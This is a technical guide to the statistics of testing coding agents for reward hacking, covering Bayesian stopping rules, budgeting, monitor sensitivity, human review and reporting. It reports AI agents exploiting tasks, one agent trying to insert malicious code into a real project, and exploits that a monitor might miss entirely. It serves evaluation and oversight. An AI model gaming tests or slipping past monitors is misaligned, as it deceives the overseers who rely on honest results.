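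Severe actions need a separate stopping rule. In AISI's exercise with open internet access, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. This happened in one episode out of 122, or 0.8%, so a rule triggered only by rates above 5% would have let the exercise continue. For actions that could harm outsiders, the exercise should halt at the first confirmed case and resume only after someone has found the cause.

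### A Bayesian safety rule

For less severe exploits, an evaluator may want to know how probable it is that the exploit rate exceeds some limit. *Bayesian* methods answer this directly. The evaluator describes what is known before the test with a *prior distribution* over possible rates, and the data turn it into a *posterior distribution*. A convenient prior for a rate is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which carries about as much information as a exploits in a + b earlier episodes. After k exploits in n new episodes, the posterior is

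Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

Suppose experience with similar agents suggests a rate of about 5%, and the evaluator chooses Beta(1, 19). Two exploits in 20 episodes give Beta(3, 37), and the probability that the rate exceeds 5% rises from 38% to 69%. The same data lead elsewhere from other priors:

| Prior | Average rate under the prior | Chance of a rate above 5% before testing | After 2 exploits in 20 | After 10 exploits in 100 |
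|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| Beta(5, 95) | 5% | 44% | 61% | 92% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.6% | 6% | 59% |

Beta(1, 1) treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so it gives a 95% probability to a rate above 5% before the first episode. Two exploits in 20 episodes slightly lower that probability. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give weight to values already known to be unlikely. It also notes that the prior matters most in small samples and at early looks, as the last two columns of the table show.

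The probability at which the evaluator should pause depends on how harmful a needless pause would be compared with continuing to run an agent that is over the limit. At 69%, pausing is better unless the needless pause would be more than 2.2 times as harmful (0.69/0.31). With a Beta(1, 19) prior and a 90% threshold, the evaluator pauses after three exploits within 16 episodes, four within 30 or five within 44. The agent in the running example, with four exploits in 20 episodes, has a 96% probability of being over the limit.

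### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

Two evaluators each observe two exploits in 20 episodes, with the second exploit in the last episode. The first evaluator planned to run 20 episodes, while the second planned to continue until the second exploit. Both want to know whether the exploit rate could be as high as 25%. For the first evaluator, the p-value is the probability of two or fewer exploits in 20 episodes at that rate, which is 9.1%. For the second, it is the probability of needing 20 or more episodes to reach two exploits, which is 3.1%. At the 5% level, the second evaluator can rule out a rate of 25% and the first cannot, although they saw the same episodes.

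Bayesians consider this absurd. The probability of the observed sequence is p²(1 − p)¹⁸ under either plan, so both evaluators reach the same posterior if they start with the same prior. Bayesians conclude that an evaluator's intentions about stopping are irrelevant to what can be inferred about the agent from the data. Statisticians call this the *stopping rule principle*.

Frequentists, who judge a method by its error rates over repeated use, reply that the intentions affect how often the method goes wrong. For example, if an agent's true exploit rate is exactly 5%, every alarm from the rule that pauses at 90% is false. If the evaluator checks once, after 100 episodes, the alarm goes off 6% of the time. It goes off 10% of the time with checks after every 20 episodes, and 17% with a check after every episode. If testing never ended, an alarm would be certain. Holmes and Walker raise this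 objection to Bayesian trial designs, which generally give no explicit guarantee about false positives.

Both sides are right, because their figures measure different things. The 17% is the share of agents with a true rate of exactly 5% that trigger the alarm. The Bayesian figure describes only the agents that trigger it. At least 90% of them have true rates above 5%, no matter how often the evaluator checks, provided that agents' true rates follow the prior. If nearly all the agents instead have rates around 4% or 5%, most alarms would be false, and the evaluator could not tell from the posterior probabilities.

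The FDA accepts both positions under different conditions. If the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, a sponsor may interpret the posterior directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit means a 2% probability of no benefit. If the prior carries little information, or the Bayesian calculation is mainly a way to run a complicated design, the sponsor can simulate the trial and adjust the threshold until the one-sided false positive rate is low enough, typically 2.5%. In the example with five checks, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% lowers the false alarm rate from 10% to about 6%. A sceptical prior also reduces false alarms, because early results have to be more extreme to overcome it.

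Few evaluators have good enough data on comparable agents to justify taking the posterior at face value, and a new model may differ from all its predecessors. Evaluators should therefore simulate the stopping rule at several assumed true exploit rates before the evaluation starts, and publish the false alarm rates along with the prior.

### Bayesian stopping for language models

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a Bayesian stopping tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The tool tracks the *credible interval*, the range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability. It ends the run when the 97% interval for the average score is less than 5 points wide. If the interval stops shrinking before then, a fallback rule can end the run. The tool can also stop repeating individual questions once their results are clear.

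Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, most with 200 questions asked ten times each. Pilditch ran all 2,000 trials, so the complete result could be compared with the result at the point where the tool would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. It would have changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

The pass/fail settings saved at least 59%, more than the width target alone would suggest. At a score near 50%, a 97% interval 5 points wide takes about 1,900 independent trials. The tool can stop sooner because it estimates the average over the benchmark's questions only, so variation between questions adds little uncertainty. The fallback rule also lets it stop sooner. Many of the saved trials were repeats of the same questions. An agent benchmark with 100 tasks and one episode each has far fewer trials to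 cut, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner designs.

The method assumes that the questions come in random order and that the trials within a group are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. As with Wald's test, a changing agent or an unshuffled benchmark can violate these assumptions. The evaluation software can shuffle the questions but doesn't by default.

A narrow interval can also be wrong. In simulations of pass/fail data, intervals with a stated probability of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples and stresses that the tool guarantees the width of the interval, not how often it contains the true value. The stopping rule principle doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't ensure that the model behind the posterior fits the data. The principle also doesn't strictly cover decisions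 about individual questions, because the tool calculates their priors from the data, though Pilditch argues that the effect of this soon fades.

The tool requires a narrower interval when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to shrink to 1 point. With a flat prior and no successes, that takes 348 trials instead of 68. None of the nine settings scored low enough to trigger this adjustment, which Pilditch tested separately.

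The adjustment applies only at the low end, so an evaluator looking for exploits has to score an exploit as 1 and a clean episode as 0. With the labels reversed, an agent that exploits in 0.5% of episodes scores 99.5%, so the adjustment doesn't apply and the tool would stop early.

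## An evaluation budget worked through

Suppose a company is considering a coding agent and can run at most 300 episodes to test it. The company wants to estimate the agent's clean success rate and decide whether its exploit rate is tolerable (1% or less) or intolerable (5% or more). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates close to these. Agents exploited 6.5% of episodes at first and 0.8% after the researchers hardened the environment, while the success rate stayed at about 83%.

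### 300 tasks once or 60 tasks five times

The company could run 300 tasks once each or 60 tasks five times each. The table assumes a within-task correlation of 0.3. It also includes a compromise of 250 tasks run once each, which leaves 50 episodes for other uses.

| | 60 tasks, five times | 300 tasks, once | 250 tasks, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equivalent independent episodes | 136 | 300 | 250 |
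| 95% margin at a success rate of 50% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Upper bound on the exploit rate if none appear | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| The same bound if the monitor catches 80% | 2.75% | 1.25% | 1.5% |

A correlation of 0.3 is optimistic for the design with repeats, since the coding agents discussed earlier had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.74. At 0.7, five attempts at each of 60 tasks provide as much information as 79 independent episodes, and the margin grows to 11 points. Exploits may be even more strongly correlated. If an agent either always or never exploits a given task, the whole budget gives the company only 60 independent observations. A clean result is then compatible with an exploit rate of up to 4.9%, just below the rate it considers intolerable.

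Sometimes there are too few tasks to avoid running each one several times. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 software projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran every agent five times per project. If runs on the same project have a correlation of 0.3, those 100 episodes give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The published error bars treat all 100 as independent, so at that correlation they are too narrow by a factor of about 1.5 for predicting success on new projects.

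Repeated runs are also worth including in the budget because they show how stable the agent is and help to check a suspicious result. Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 points on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.3-point lead on a single task. After three new runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 points and the lead on that task was zero.

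### Four stages

The company therefore runs 250 different tasks once each and keeps 50 episodes for repeats. It uses 20 of these in a pilot and holds back the other 30 until something looks suspicious.

| Stage | Episodes | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 tasks, twice each | Continue, repair the setup and start again, or give up |
| Main run | 230 more tasks, once each | Intolerable at the sixth confirmed exploit, tolerable with four or fewer at the end, inconclusive with exactly five |
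| Human reading | No new episodes | Confirm or dismiss each flag, and revise the monitor if it has missed an exploit |
| Targeted repeats | Up to 30 | Look for a loophole if the exploit recurs, otherwise record it as occasional |

In the pilot, people read all 40 transcripts, mainly to find broken tasks and faults in the setup. Such faults are common. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed episodes and found that 141 had crashed before the agent took its first step. The pilot also gives a first estimate of the cost per episode and the number of false alarms.

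Forty episodes are too few to estimate the within-task correlation precisely. An estimate of 0.3 from 20 pairs has a standard error of about 0.2. The imprecision matters little here, because the margin for 250 single attempts doesn't depend on the correlation.

The pilot will contain too few exploits to measure the monitor's sensitivity, so the company also tests the monitor on 50 known exploits from earlier evaluations. If the monitor catches 40, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with an interval of 66% to 90%. When known cases are scarce, an evaluator can construct some. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing pairs of similar computer tasks, then matched each recording with the other task's instruction. This gave them competent-looking work that broke a requirement.

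A second detection method can also indicate how much the first one misses. In one set of episodes, METR found four exploits with a monitor and three by looking for unusually high scores. Two were found both ways, so there were five different exploits in all. If the methods miss exploits independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3/2 = 6, which means both missed about one. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. With counts this small, it is only a rough guide.

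If the agent, the tasks and the scaffold stay the same after the pilot, the first attempts at the 20 tasks count towards the 250. The company can still change the monitor, because it can relabel the saved transcripts. It repairs broken tasks but leaves loopholes open to measure how often the agent uses them.

In the main run, the company shuffles the tasks beforehand and counts exploits in that order. A person confirms every flag before it is added, so only missed exploits distort the count. With a sensitivity of 80%, true exploit rates of 1% and 5% appear as 0.8% and 4%.

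The decision rule follows from those two rates. In 250 tasks, an agent with a true rate of 1% has a 1.6% chance of reaching six confirmed exploits, and an agent with a true rate of 5% has a 2.7% chance of staying at four or fewer. The first agent would stay below five exploits 95% of the time, but five is not quite low enough to rule out a true rate of 5%. The company treats exactly five as inconclusive because counting it as either a pass or a fail would push one of the two error rates above 5%.

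Wald's test would often accept a good agent sooner, but the company needs all 250 tasks to estimate the success rate. The company can still stop at the sixth exploit. If the agent takes a severe action against outsiders, the evaluation halts immediately, regardless of the number of exploits so far.

Even when four confirmed exploits lead to a "tolerable" verdict, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.5%. After an inconclusive result, the company can plan a second evaluation with its own fixed size, but it should not keep adding tasks to the first until the count supports one verdict. Until the second evaluation is done, the lower threshold for harm is a reason to keep the agent out of unsupervised work.

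*Human reading.* Besides the flagged episodes, people read 60 unflagged ones drawn at random. If the agent exploits 5% of tasks in a way that the monitor never recognises, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one exploit. When METR checked its monitor on o3's written reasoning, it read the 15 most suspicious cases and ten random others. Finding no exploits in ten random cases would not rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate as high as 26% among the rest.

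The sample has to be random because a check of doubtful cases doesn't measure accuracy. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two model judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of episodes, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 clear cases. The paper uses those cases to examine disagreements and warns that they don't give an unbiased accuracy rate.

A random sample still contains few exploits. In one of Jarmak's examples, 20 of 1,000 items are defects, so a random sample of 100 contains about two. With two defects, missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Oversampling likely defects solves this problem, provided the evaluator reweights the results to match the defects' true frequency.

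Readers should not see the monitor's labels. In *hacktrace* (2026), an outside annotator reviewed 305 episodes, including examples of every category the judge had used, without seeing the judge's labels. The annotator and the judge agreed in 97% of cases but chose exactly the same category in only 78.5%, so counts of particular kinds of exploit are less reliable than the total.

Readers should be particularly careful with episodes in which the agent reports success. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents. The judges accepted failed work that the agent had declared complete far more often than they rejected successful work. If the readers find one exploit among the 60 unflagged episodes, it represents three or four in the main run. In that case, the company revises the monitor and relabels all the transcripts before it declares the agent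 tolerable.

The company uses the 30 episodes in reserve for targeted repeats. After each confirmed exploit, it runs that task five more times, and people read all five transcripts. The reserve is enough for six tasks. METR did something similar with its own data. It had found exploits in three groups of tasks by looking at high scores, then read every episode in those groups. It found many more, because many attempts at exploitation had failed and so hadn't produced high scores.

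The repeats don't count towards the success rate or the exploit rate, because the company chose those tasks for being suspicious. If an exploit recurs, the company looks for the loophole, closes it and compares the two versions of the task. If nothing suspicious turns up, it can use the reserve to measure stability on randomly chosen tasks.

### Two agents in the same evaluation

One hypothetical agent, the occasional exploiter, has a 1% chance of exploiting any task on any attempt. Another, the dependable exploiter, always exploits the same 5% of tasks and never exploits the others. OpenAI's o3 resembled the first on some tasks and the second on others.

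| Result | Occasional exploiter | Dependable exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| At least one exploit in the pilot | 33% | 64% |
| At least one confirmed exploit in 250 tasks | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Verdict "tolerable" | 95% | 3% |
| Verdict "inconclusive" | 4% | 4% |
| Verdict "intolerable" | 2% | 94% |
| Another exploit in five repeats of an exploited task | 5% | 100% |
| Exploit among 60 unflagged episodes, if the monitor misses them all | 45% | 95% |

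The pilot will probably miss an agent that cheats only occasionally. The main run will usually produce about two confirmed exploits, on unrelated tasks. When the company repeats those tasks, the agent will most likely do them honestly every time. There may be no particular loophole to close, and the company has to decide whether it can accept an agent that cheats about once in 100 tasks.

The pilot is often enough to detect the dependable exploiter, because the agent exploits the same task twice. The occasional exploiter would exploit one of the 20 pilot tasks twice in only about one in 500 evaluations. If the pilot contains no task that the dependable exploiter cheats on, the main run usually detects the agent, and the sixth confirmed exploit comes after about 150 tasks on average. The repeats then show that the exploits depend on the tasks, so the company has something to fix.

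These figures assume that the monitor misses one exploit in five at random. But an agent that always uses the same trick may escape the monitor completely. The main run would then contain no confirmed exploits, and only the 60 unflagged transcripts would be likely to reveal the problem.

Desai and colleagues found similar contrasts between real agents. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted an exploit in 0.5% of its 200 episodes, and GPT-5.5 did so in 26% of its 200. Both rates come from the same 20 projects, so Opus 4.7's single exploit is much weaker evidence of a low rate than one exploit in 200 different tasks would be.

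### What the evaluation costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 episodes for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 300 episodes would cost about $550. Longer tasks can cost far more, and Desai and colleagues report that single episodes can cost hundreds of dollars. Their episodes used a mean of 27.2 million tokens but a median of 7.6 million, so a few very long episodes can use up much of a budget, and a pilot may easily include none of them. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recommends tracking actual spending during an evaluation and allowing for overruns.

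Automatic review is cheap, at $0.40 per transcript for GPT-5.5 with tools, the most accurate judge that Lù and colleagues tested. Human review is much slower. Two rounds took 2.9 hours per recording, and the median recording had 121 steps. Sun and colleagues needed roughly 800 hours for 1,019 finished transcripts, or about 47 minutes each, which includes the time for three readers and a further review of disagreements.

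The trained annotators in *TRACER* (2026) earned 50 yuan an hour, about $7. The company may need engineers instead, because METR found that recognising an exploit can require careful reading of code and familiarity with the task. The table assumes these engineers are paid $100 an hour. It also assumes that people read the 40 pilot transcripts, about 15 flagged episodes, 60 unflagged ones and 30 repeats, or about 145 in total.

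| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 300 at $1.84 | $550 |
| Monitor | 300 at $0.40 | $120 |
| Annotators, 47 minutes per transcript | 114 hours at $7 | $800 |
| Annotators, 2.9 hours per transcript | 420 hours at $7 | $2,900 |
| Engineers, 2.9 hours per transcript | 420 hours at $100 | $42,000 |

The last three rows are alternatives. In each, reading costs more than running the agent, and 420 hours is more than ten weeks of work for one person. AISI notes that such checking already delays its results, while faster releases put outside evaluators under pressure to finish sooner.

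When reading is the larger expense, the company should spend any extra money on new episodes and have people read only the flagged ones. At an exploit rate of 1%, a new episode has a 0.8% chance of producing an exploit the monitor catches, while an unflagged transcript has about a 0.2% chance of containing one the monitor missed. If 5% of clean episodes cause false alarms, reading unflagged transcripts finds more exploits per dollar only when reading one costs less than about 27% as much as running and monitoring a new episode.

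When a new episode with monitoring costs $2.24, the limit is $0.60, which pays an annotator for five minutes. At $300 per episode, the limit is about $80, so it would make sense to read every transcript, since 2.9 hours of an annotator's time costs only about $20. Even when reading is expensive, the company should keep the random sample of 60, because running new episodes can't reveal an exploit that the monitor always misses. If such an exploit occurs in 5% of episodes, cutting the sample to 30 would halve its cost but reduce the chance of finding the exploit from 95% to 79%.

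The cost of reading also affects how often to repeat each task when the company has to write the tasks itself. For a fixed amount of money, the number of attempts per task that gives the most precise success rate is

m = √[(C_T/C_E) · (1 − ρ)/ρ],

where C_T is the cost of adding a task, C_E is the cost of an episode including its review, and ρ is the within-task correlation. Lù and colleagues' annotators took four hours to write and record each task, which is $28 at $7 an hour. If only the monitor reviews the episodes, C_E is $2.24 and m is 5.4 at a correlation of 0.3. If people spend 2.9 hours on every transcript, C_E rises to $22.54 and m falls to 1.7. Expensive review therefore favours more tasks with fewer attempts at each. If suitable tasks already exist and cost nothing to add, one attempt per task is best at any price of review.

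A company choosing among many agents does not need to run this full plan on each one. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* examined successive halving, which gives every candidate a small test and concentrates further episodes on the best ones. On SWE-bench, this method met the researchers' target for choosing a good agent at 6.6% of the cost of running everything. The company can then run the full plan on the winner, using new tasks because luck probably inflated the agent's earlier score.

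### What to fix in advance and what to report

The exploit rate depends on which actions count as exploits. Of Desai and colleagues' 1,300 episodes, 13.8% contained at least one action that looked like an attempted exploit, 10.2% ended with an exploit in the submitted work, and none earned a passing score through an exploit. *BenchShield* notes that benchmarks also differ in how they treat honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit.

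The company also needs a rule for unfinished episodes. Wiedmann and colleagues warn that a ranking based only on completed episodes can depend on which ones finished. In this plan, the company counts an episode as a failure if the agent runs out of time, and reruns it if the company's own server crashed before the agent started.

Before the first episode, the company should write down:

- the kind of work the tasks represent, how it drew them and their random order
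- the exact model version, scaffold, tools and time limit
- what counts as an exploit, and that a pass obtained through one counts as a failure
- how it treats crashes, unfinished episodes and disputed labels
- the monitor's instructions and threshold, and how many unflagged transcripts people will read
- the limits of 1% and 5%, the rule for four, five or six exploits, and the actions that halt the evaluation at once
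- the use of the 30 reserve episodes and the maximum spending

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting the unit of analysis, the agent's opportunity to inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after the loophole was closed. The company's report should also include:

- the number of tasks as well as episodes, with a result for every attempt
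- the recorded score and the clean success rate, each with its interval
- the number of flagged episodes, confirmed exploits and exploits found in unflagged transcripts
- the monitor's measured error rates and the number of cases behind them
- the bound or interval for the exploit rate, adjusted for missed exploits
- the stage at which the evaluation ended, its verdict and any departure from the plan
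- the results of the targeted repeats, separate from the main rates
- the actual cost of the episodes and the hours of human reading
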